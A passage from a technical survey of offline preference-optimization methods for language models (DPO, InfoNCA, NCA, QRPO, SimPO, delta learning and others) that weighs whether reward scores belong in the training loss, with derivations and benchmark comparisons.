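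Sampling from the model during training is a more direct check against probability moving to bad responses. If the model starts to produce a bad response, the reward model gives it a low score, and the next update makes it less likely. RLOO always samples this way, and the squared loss on score gaps gives the same protection when its pairs are newly sampled from the model. The protection depends on where the pairs come from, so a developer who wants it has to give up the fixed file of pairs that made DPO convenient.

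## The case for fitting each response to its own score

On a single pair, a loss on score gaps controls only the ratio between two probabilities, so both responses can still become less likely. Some researchers would therefore drop the comparison and pull each response toward a probability set by its own score. The optimal model of the KL-regularized objective already defines such a target:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = s(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$$

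A response scored 9 should gain probability if 9 is above the threshold $\beta\log Z(x)$, whether the other response in the pair scored 8 or 1. DPO cancels this threshold, but a method that fits responses one at a time has to estimate it, learn it, or transform the scores so that the threshold is known.

### InfoNCA and the step back to DPO

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, start from noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that trains a model to tell real samples from noise. Suppose that $K$ responses to a prompt include one sample from the optimal model $\pi^*$ and $K-1$ samples from the reference model, in random order. If response $i$ is the one from $\pi^*$, the probability of seeing this set is

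$$\pi^*(y_i\mid x)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\prod_{j=1}^{K}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)$$

The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns these numbers into probabilities. The remaining ratio is $e^{s_i/\alpha}/Z(x)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $Z(x)$ cancels too. The probability that response $i$ came from $\pi^*$ is therefore

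$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\alpha}}$$

The InfoNCA loss trains the model's implicit rewards to reproduce these probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}$$

For four responses scored 9, 8, 1 and 1, with $\alpha = 1$, $p_i$ is 73% for the first, 27% for the second and 0.02% for each of the last two. All four responses enter the loss, so a dataset's builders don't have to throw two of them away.

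With two responses, the target probability $p_i$ of the better one is $\sigma(\Delta/\alpha)$, and InfoNCA has the same gradient as NVIDIA's RPO with $\eta = 1/\alpha$. Like RPO, InfoNCA turns into DPO as this target approaches 1, either because $\alpha$ shrinks or because the score gap $\Delta$ grows. InfoNCA still compares responses with each other, so the best response can lose probability.

### How NCA sets a level for each response

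NCA, the other loss from Chen and colleagues, replaces the set of $K$ responses with a single one, which comes from $\pi^*$ or from the reference model with equal probability. The probability that it came from $\pi^*$ is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{\alpha}-\log Z(x)\right)$$

The trained model's estimate of this probability is $\sigma(\hat r)$. (The derivation sets $\beta$ to 1, but in practice it is an adjustable scale on the implicit reward.) Since $Z(x)$ no longer cancels, Chen and colleagues estimate it from the average of $e^{s_j/\alpha}$ over the $K$ responses in the dataset. The loss is then

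$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[p_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i) + \frac1K\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\right]$$

The first term pushes each implicit reward up, more strongly for higher scores, and the second pushes all of them down equally. The two terms balance where the derivative is zero, at $\hat r_i = \log(Kp_i)$. Each response therefore has its own target, which is positive when $p_i$ is above $1/K$. If all the responses are at their targets and then become less likely by the same factor, the loss rises, whereas the InfoNCA loss would stay the same.

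The quality of the target depends on which responses the loss includes. The earlier prompt had ten equally likely responses, one scored 9, one scored 8 and eight scored 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the targets are as follows.

| Responses in the loss | Target for the 9 | Target for the 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| 9, 8, 1 and 1 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| All ten | 1.99 | 0.99 |

The last row gives the exact targets. When trained on the pair alone, NCA still makes the response scored 8 less likely, but only down to a limit. Adding two poor responses is enough to make the target for the response scored 8 positive.

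### Results on UltraFeedback and on reasoning tasks

Chen and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with both losses. Their DPO baseline paired the best response with a random one of the others, as Zephyr did. They also ran DPO on the best response paired with each of the other three, and on all six pairs. GPT-4 graded the models' answers on MT-Bench and an early version of AlpacaEval, and human raters compared some of the models with the DPO baseline on MT-Bench questions.

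| Method | Responses per prompt | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Human win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs | 4 | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, six pairs | 4 | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 2 | 7.38 | 90.7 | – |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 2 | 7.32 | 89.9 | – |
| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

With two responses per prompt, neither loss did noticeably better than DPO, so the scores alone added very little. The improvement came from adding a third and fourth response. Even then, human raters liked responses from DPO trained on three pairs about as much as those from either new loss.

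The default temperature may explain this. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 10, this makes $p_i$ practically 1 for a response scored 9 against one scored 8. Dividing the scores by ten first would still give 0.99995, so the scores do little more than identify the best response. Without that division, NCA's target for the response scored 8 in the set of four falls from 0.07 to about −99, and the loss no longer protects a good response that narrowly lost. Chen and colleagues also tried values of $\alpha$ up to 3.33 and found that performance depended more on $\beta$.

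NCA's largest gains came on data without any scores. Chen and colleagues trained models on preference pairs from UltraFeedback and from UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, coding and other reasoning. The 7B model's average score across eight benchmarks was 24.5% before preference training, 25.5% with DPO and 35.7% with NCA. For the larger Mixtral-8×7B, the average was 56.3% before preference training, 50.1% with DPO and 57.9% with NCA.

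About three-quarters of NCA's lead over DPO on the 7B model came from two sets of elementary math word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv. DPO did better on the coding test HumanEval (31.7% against 26.8%). The larger model's results are more even across tests, and there DPO lowered the SVAMP score from 85.9% to 67.3% and the HumanEval score from 61.0% to 47.6%.

Consistent with the theory, preferred responses became less likely during training with DPO and more likely with NCA, both for pairs and for scored responses. Chen and colleagues suspect that this explains the reasoning results, because the preferred response in such tasks is often the correct answer. This is plausible, but the experiments don't separate this effect from other differences between the methods. On UltraFeedback, for example, NCA also kept the model closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.39 compared with 0.53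 for DPO.

Staying close to the preferred responses also means copying their mistakes. One UltraFeedback prompt asks how many times the word "a" occurs in a sentence that contains it twice. The preferred answer, scored 9, is three. The NCA-trained model also answered three, while the DPO-trained model answered 11.

All these results date from 2024 and come from models far weaker than current ones. They support constraining each response's own probability, at least for reasoning, but they are weak evidence for adding reward scores.

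### When the winner has a low score

The best response in a set always has a $p_i$ of at least $1/K$, so NCA never gives it a negative target. Viano and colleagues question whether that is always desirable, since their intuition is that a winner with a low rating should be allowed to lose probability. They add that an ordinary imitation term in the loss can also keep the winner likely.

This objection applies to NCA's formula because it depends only on differences between scores. Two responses scored 2 and 1 get the same targets as two scored 9 and 8 (0.38 and −0.62 at $\alpha = 1$). In the ten-response example, the true threshold is about 7.0, so a response scored 2 should become much less likely even if it was paired with a response scored 1.

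A response with a low score should still gain probability if it is better than what the reference model would otherwise write. For example, if the model almost always writes answers scored 1, an answer scored 2 should gain probability. NCA's derivation includes this comparison because it assumes that the $K$ responses are samples from the reference model. UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of other models, so their scores can give a poor estimate of the threshold above which a response should gain probability.

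### Quantile rewards

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, address the threshold directly, first showing that it is hard to estimate from raw scores. If the scores of the reference model's responses follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1, a usable estimate of $Z(x)$ takes about $10^{40}$ samples, because rare high scores dominate the average.

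Their method, QRPO, replaces each score with a quantile, $q(x,y)$, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Whatever the original scores look like, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (ignoring ties). The average of $e^{q/\beta}$ is then a simple integral:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

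This is the same for every prompt, so the model can fit each response separately with a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}} = \Big(q(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\Big)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77, so a response gains probability only if it scores at least as well as 77% of what the reference model writes. If a response scored 8 lost to one scored 9 but is at the 90th percentile, QRPO trains the model to make it about 3.7 times as likely as under the reference model. If a response scored 2 beat one scored 1 but is only at the 10th percentile, QRPO trains the model to make it about 800 times less likely. QRPO therefore avoids the objection to NCA, and it can raise or lower the probability of both responses in a pair.

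The targets are also small. At $\beta = 0.1$, even the best possible response should become only about ten times as likely, a far smaller change than fitting a raw score gap of 8 requires.

In one run at this setting, the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. The chosen responses lost probability at first but ended up more likely than under the reference model, while the rejected ones ended up less likely, as expected from their targets. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the initial loss to the larger gradients on rejected responses, which affected the chosen ones until the model learned to separate them. Giving each response its own target can therefore correct displacement, although it did not prevent it in this run.

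The experiments compared QRPO with DPO, with REBEL, which fits score gaps, and with SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length. Each method had 225 training runs, and the same reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the scores and ranked the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the best model from each method.

| Model and prompts | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
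|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO never did worse than the other methods, but it had a large lead over DPO only for Llama on UltraFeedback. Although REBEL uses the size of every score gap, it did not do meaningfully better than DPO. On LeetCode programming problems, where the score is the share of tests that a solution passes, QRPO reached 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%.

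Quantiles also discard information. Once scores become quantiles, the difference between an 8 and a 9 depends only on how many of the reference model's responses score between them. Matrenok and colleagues estimated the quantiles very coarsely, using one reference response per prompt for the best Magpie-Air models and three for the best UltraFeedback models. With one reference response, the estimated quantile is 0 or 1 and shows only whether the scored response did at least as well. Those results therefore depend more on comparing responses with the reference model's output than on finely graded scores.

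### Reward Alignment Optimization

In *Reward Alignment Optimization*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2026) keep an explicit reward model and use it to set an exact target probability for each response. Their method, RAO, trains the language model offline toward these targets. They handle the threshold with a principle they call prefix consistency, which links the normalization terms of prompts that begin with the same text.

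The optimal model already implies a link of this kind. Let $u$ be the opening words of a response to $x$, and let $xu$ be the longer prompt formed by adding them to $x$. If the reward model gives the whole text the same score wherever the prompt ends, then summing $\pi^*$ over all continuations of $u$ gives

$$\beta\log Z(xu) - \beta\log Z(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(u\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u\mid x)}$$

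The two thresholds differ by the implicit reward of the opening words. This relation links each prompt to its beginning, so two prompts that share a beginning are also linked to each other. A method can then relate scores across prompts, which DPO's subtraction rules out, as well as among responses to one prompt.

Li and colleagues report that RAO consistently outperformed existing direct alignment methods on several base models and let them control the target distribution. They also say it prevents preferred responses from becoming less likely. If that holds for every preferred response, including one scored 2 that was preferred to one scored 1, the objection to NCA also applies to RAO.

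Zhang and Zuo (2026) also use a reward model to build a target distribution, but over a finite set of candidate responses. Their method is closer to InfoNCA, whose targets likewise depend on which candidates are in the set.

### Making scores comparable across prompts

If a judge scores every response to a prompt two points too low, the threshold for that prompt also falls by two points, and the exact targets don't change. The error matters when a method infers the threshold from other prompts, as it must when the dataset has only one scored response per prompt.

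Direct Reward Optimization, a 2024 method, trains a second network to predict the threshold alongside the language model. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) describes this joint training as a source of high variance and normalizes the rewards from the data instead, so it needs no second network. Both approaches can use ordinary ratings of single answers, such as a user's score for a chatbot's reply, but they need a judge whose standards are reasonably consistent across prompts.

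QRPO avoids this requirement but needs more computation. For a dataset with as many prompts as UltraFeedback, using three reference responses per prompt means generating and scoring about 192,000 extra responses. More reference responses helped most when the training responses also came from the reference model, because their scores then fell where the quantile estimate was densest. The same judge has to score the old and new responses, so a developer computing quantiles from UltraFeedback's stored GPT-4 scores would also need GPT-4 to score the new responses.

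## The case for leaving scores out of the training objective

Every loss that contains scores depends on the judge's scale, and a loss that fits individual scores also needs a threshold for each prompt. Keeping scores out of the loss avoids both problems, and researchers give other reasons for doing so. Some think rankings are enough if the pairs are good. Others think DPO's failures should be fixed with better regularization, or that a reliable scorer is more useful for grading the model's own new responses during training.

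### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when both are worse than what it could write. They removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on the remaining chosen responses lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5.

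In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues simplified Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. In the original recipe, strong models (some with more than 70 billion parameters) answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and a lower-scoring one the rejected response. Geng and colleagues used no judge and, for every prompt, chose a small model's answer over that of an even smaller model from the same family. They then trained Tülu 3's 8B supervised fine-tuning checkpoint on these pairs with DPO.

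| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, ranked by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B, whose answers the model was trained to prefer, averages only 57.5 on these benchmarks, about six points below the trained model. GPT-4o's judgments differed from about a fifth of the labels based on model size, but correcting those labels didn't raise the trained model's average.

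Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends on its cosine similarity to the true vector. Write $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the similarities of the stronger and weaker teachers, and $\alpha_0$ for the student's. Training moves the student toward the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one, which helps if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle$$

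where each $e$ is the part of a model's normalized vector that points away from the truth. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the left side is 0.072. In high dimensions, the teachers' errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's, so the right side is close to zero and the student improves, provided training stops before it absorbs too many of their errors.

A larger quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average score gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then leveled off. Two of the datasets, which paired answers from the 72B model with answers from the 32B or 14B model, made the model worse than no preference training, and both the chosen and the rejected responses became less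 likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses were much better than what the model being trained could write, so training made good behavior less likely. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the question-answering benchmark MuSiQue by 1.3 points.

People who fit individual scores can reasonably cite the 72B case in reply. If both answers score higher than nearly everything the student model writes, QRPO would raise the probability of both, whereas DPO uses only the fact that one was preferred to the other.

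A smaller experiment supports fitting the score gap. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two. Its average number of headings rose from 5.9 to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. A loss with no upper limit can push a difference of one heading this far. The increase is a gain if more headings are always better, but for most qualities that a judge scores, more is not always better.

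### Choosing the pairs

If scores affect only the choice of pairs, it matters how developers choose. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while holding the other fixed. When they always rejected the worst response, replacing a low-quality chosen response with the best available one raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always chose the best response, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response they rejected.

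Another comparison separated the quality of the chosen responses from the score gap between chosen and rejected responses. Using better chosen responses with about the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

Their theory gives a reason. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

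$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so the model learns to write like the chosen responses and no better.

Geng and colleagues found almost the opposite, that the quality of the chosen response hardly matters once it reaches the student's own level. The two groups measured different things. Pan and colleagues' largest differences are on AlpacaEval, which is only one of the 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average. In Pan and colleagues' comparison at equal gaps, better chosen responses added only 0.7 and 2.8 points on the math benchmark GSM8K.

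Pan and colleagues found that the score gap made little difference, which weakens the case for methods that fit it. Their results offer more support for using individual scores. To hold the gap constant while improving the chosen responses, they had to improve the rejected ones too, and the gap doesn't reflect that change. But a developer could get much of the benefit by discarding pairs with poor chosen responses, without changing the loss.

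Choosing preference pairs with a better scorer can also help more than changing the loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a small ranking model called PairRM, and kept the best and worst. When the stronger reward model ArmoRM scored the responses for Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.2% to 51.9% and SimPO's from 43.8% to 55.6%, according to results compiled by Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *ξ-DPO*. Switching from DPO to SimPO on the same data added less than four points. All these runs used the scores only to choose the training pairs.

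Papers agree less about how far apart the two scores should be. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, drew 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three ranges of score gap. DPO worked best on the widest gaps and worst on the narrowest. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that wide gaps make pairs less informative, because the gradient weight is near zero once the model separates the two responses easily. But *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that this weight depends on the implicit reward gap, which starts at zero for every pair. Strict filtering also discards a lot of data. In the same paper's experiments, raising the minimum score gap from one to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends a rejected response whose reward is about two standard deviations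 below the mean for its prompt.

Pang and colleagues keep the close pairs in training. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a score gap below 1. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the pairs with gaps of at least 0.5, then trains the model to imitate the chosen response in the other 7,387, so DPO never pushes down a response that narrowly lost. This is a crude use of the score gap, which only determines which of two losses applies to a pair. The gap also doesn't measure how good either response is, so the model learns to imitate the chosen response even when both responses in a close pair are poor.

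For reasoning tasks, a natural way to build preference pairs is to choose a correct solution and reject an incorrect one. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much correctness matters by training Nemotron-8B on all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions to the same 3,500 problems. The base model scored about 71.1% on mathematics. Every combination raised this, to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen solution was incorrect and the rejected one correct. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But preferring incorrect solutions shouldn't select for better reasoning, so some of the gain may come from further training of any kind.

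A judge model rated the solutions on five aspects of reasoning, and the pairs with the widest rating gaps were used for training. Training on the top 5,000 pairs matched or beat training on the full set of 16,500. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the last.

Two other studies suggest that selecting pairs carefully may not always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares selection strategies for DPO on freshly sampled responses, with a fixed labeling budget, and finds random selection hard to outperform. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), two selection rules that shared only 15% of their pairs produced almost equally good models.

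### Adding a supervised term

Better pairs still leave the loss free to move probability to responses outside the data. The simplest remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for imitating the chosen response, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-4. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that this term has a theoretical justification. They start from a contest between the policy and an adversary who picks the reward function:

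$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\Big\}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ is the usual loss for fitting a reward model to the pairs, $\eta$ sets the adversary's strength, and $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is a baseline policy whose responses the data cover well. The adversary chooses a reward that fits the pairs but scores the policy low. If the policy favors responses that appear in no pair, the adversary can give them low rewards without worsening the fit. The policy therefore does best when it favors responses that the data support.

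Under mild conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. For a fixed reward, the best policy $\pi_r$ is then the closed-form solution from DPO's derivation, and the policy's average reward minus its KL penalty equals $\beta\log Z(x)$. The baseline's average reward contains the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels, leaving (up to a constant)

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

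If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy the data cover well, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons.

In one example, three responses, a, b and c, have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The training data contain a single pair, in which a is preferred to b. DPO's loss is lowest when the model gives b zero probability, however it splits the rest between a and c, so the model may produce a and c half the time each. With the supervised term added to the loss, the model always produces a.

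The term also changes the direction of the update on a pair, whereas a score gap can change only its size.

But the supervised term trains the model to imitate every chosen response, including one that scored 2, so NVIDIA combined it with a quality filter. It also fits badly with delta learning. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, imitating weak chosen responses made the model much worse, so a strong supervised term would probably undo some of what the model learned from comparing those responses with the rejected ones. A developer could use scores to decide which chosen responses the model should imitate.

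### Length normalization, margins and other regularizers

Meng and colleagues point to a mismatch between DPO's implicit reward and the way a model generates text. After DPO training, only about half the training pairs had a chosen response with a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. SimPO therefore trains on that average directly. Write $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the averages of the chosen and rejected responses, each of which is the response's total log-probability divided by its number of tokens. With a fixed margin $\gamma$, the loss is

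$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

If SimPO did not divide a response's log-probability by its length, longer chosen responses would start with lower scores because every extra token lowers the total, and the model would have to inflate the probabilities of long texts to compensate. SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% under DPO to 21.5% for a Mistral-7B base model, and from 26.8% to 32.1% for the instruction-tuned model.

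SimPO uses the same margin whether a response scored 9 is paired with one scored 8 or one scored 1, and its loss keeps falling after the model reaches that margin. If scores are available, the margin could vary with the score gap, as Amini and colleagues did for DPO. SimPO's loss also depends only on the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities, so both responses can become less likely during training.

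Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), a 2024 method from Huang and colleagues, keeps the reference model but replaces the logarithm in the implicit reward. If $\rho$ is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, DPO uses $\log\rho$ and χPO uses $\rho + \log\rho$. Starting from $\rho = 1$, a response must become about 22,000 times as likely to raise DPO's expression by 10, but only 8.8 times as likely to raise χPO's by the same amount. This makes it much harder for the model to concentrate probability on a few responses that seem good. χPO also clips the difference in implicit reward between the two responses, so training stops widening it at a set limit. The method offers less protection against responses becoming far less likely than under the reference model, because the logarithm dominates when $\rho$ is small.

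Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, use three terms and no reference model. One rewards imitation of the chosen response. Another compares the two average log-probabilities and vanishes once they differ by 1.5. The third puts a soft floor under each token $t$ of the rejected response:

$$\Big(\log\big(1+e^{-\log\pi_\theta(t\mid x)-\delta}\big)\Big)^{p}$$

With their settings ($\delta = 1.25$ and $p = 2.5$), the penalty is 0.14 for a token with 50% probability and 21 for one with 1% probability. The idea is that rejected responses usually contain fluent text and valid partial reasoning, which the model shouldn't forget.

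On Gemma3-4B, SLIME scored 6.15 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.15 for DPO and 5.03 for SimPO. Removing the imitation term lowered SLIME's score to 5.21. On Llama3.2-3B, SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench but scored lower on Arena-Hard (9.7% against 11.1%). The comparison with SimPO may be unfair because Afanasyev and Iov set SimPO's margin to 0.2, while Meng and colleagues recommend 0.5 to 1.5 and stress the need for tuning. SLIME's floor on the likelihood of rejected responses protects good responses that lost, but it is just as high for a rejected response that scored 1.

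ξ-DPO tries to make SimPO's margin easier to set. Fan and colleagues replace the difference between the two averages with the ratio

$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. A squared loss pushes $m$ up to a target $\xi$ and almost stops once it gets there. They set $\xi$ from the model's own values of $m$ before training, at the 95th percentile for data ranked by a strong reward model and the 99.9th for data ranked by a weaker one. On four models, ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points in length-controlled win rate.

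The "reward gap" in Fan and colleagues' paper is computed from the model's probabilities, not from reward scores. The ratio $m$ also doesn't determine how likely the chosen response is. Average log-probabilities of −0.5 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one give $m = 0.33$, and so do −5 and −10, although the chosen response is far less likely in the second case. The chosen responses did gain probability in their training runs, but the loss alone doesn't guarantee this.

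In one of their ablations, the win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the untrained model's 24.0%, when they let the squared loss pull $m$ back down after it passed the target. This matters for score-based losses because distillation also pulls back gaps that grow too wide, though its target varies with the scores.

### One unlucky comparison

Regularization also has limits, which Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) demonstrate in *Sail into the Headwind* with a prompt that has only three possible responses. The third has a true reward of 1 and the others 0. The starting model is already good, giving the third response 57.6% of the time and the others 21.2% each. Almost all the comparisons in the data are between the first two responses. The third appears in only one comparison, against the first, and loses by chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response would lose 27% of its comparisons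 with the first.

DPO treats that label like any other and lowers the probability of the third response. In the example, each response's logit must lie between 0 and 1, so the decline stops when all three responses are equally likely. By then, the average reward has fallen from 0.58 to 0.33. SimPO reaches the same result, as does χPO for $\beta \le 1$. IPO does too unless its regularization is strong. Even at the strongest setting in the proof, the third response's probability falls to about 45%.

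The supervised term makes this worse because the chosen response is always the first or the second, so imitating it takes still more probability from the third. Pessimism protects a model from bad responses that the data cover poorly, but here the poorly covered response is the best one.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that a dataset like this arises at least 10% of the time in their setup. A real network could learn from other prompts that the third response is good, so the example doesn't show how often the failure occurs in practice. Their experiments with Llama-3-8B do show that the remedies are unreliable. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with pairs from existing datasets or from the model's own responses.

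| Method | HelpSteer2, existing pairs | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, existing pairs | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| DPO with supervised term | 18.3 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 46.0 |
| IPO | 20.1 | 43.0 | 10.6 | 36.6 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

The supervised term beat plain DPO in only one of the four settings. Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, did best in all four. It combines length normalization and a supervised term with labels that change during training. Each label moves toward the model's current preference, so a rare pair stops influencing the model before it can change it much. This solves the problem in the example without using scores.

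Scores would also fix it, if they were accurate and independent of the label. The winner of the unlucky comparison would score 0 and the loser 1, so the score gap would be −1. With $\beta = 1$, the target for the implicit reward gap would then be −1 under distillation and about −0.4 under ML-RDPO with $V = 1$, despite the wrong label. Both losses would leave the third response at 57.6%. But if the same judge's scores had produced the label, as in UltraFeedback, the score gap would contain the same mistake.

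### Scoring fresh responses

Reinforcement learning leads to a different solution in the example. A model that samples its own responses would produce the third one more than half the time, and a reliable scorer would reward it each time. Sampling can also catch bad responses that start to gain probability and find a good response missing from the original file. Supporters conclude that anyone with a trusted scorer has little reason to score a fixed set of responses once and train on them offline.

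The controlled evidence from Pan and colleagues suggests that it matters which responses are fresh. They kept the best available responses as the chosen ones and sampled each rejected response from the model as it trained. Early in training, or when $\beta$ is small, every pair has a gradient weight of about ½, so the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

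The second average is zero because the model's probabilities always sum to one. This leaves supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a small KL penalty from the terms that this approximation omits. On UltraFeedback prompts, the online version had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain supervised fine-tuning. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. Sampling only the losing responses therefore adds little. To learn from more than the fixed chosen responses, the model also has to generate candidates for the winning side, and something has to score them.

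A small share of responses from the model itself can still improve an offline dataset. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy by adding such responses as rejected ones, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% didn't help further. They also cite earlier comparisons in which poor data and a mismatch between the data and the model hurt DPO more than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

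People who use scores offline can accept most of this. Reinforcement learning also trains on scores directly, and the RLOO update is the same as fitting score gaps on fresh samples. The disagreement is about when to generate the responses, and generating them throughout training takes a lot of compute. A developer who has a scored dataset but not enough compute for that still has to decide what to do with the scores. Online training also relies more on the scorer, which has to grade whatever the model learns to produce.

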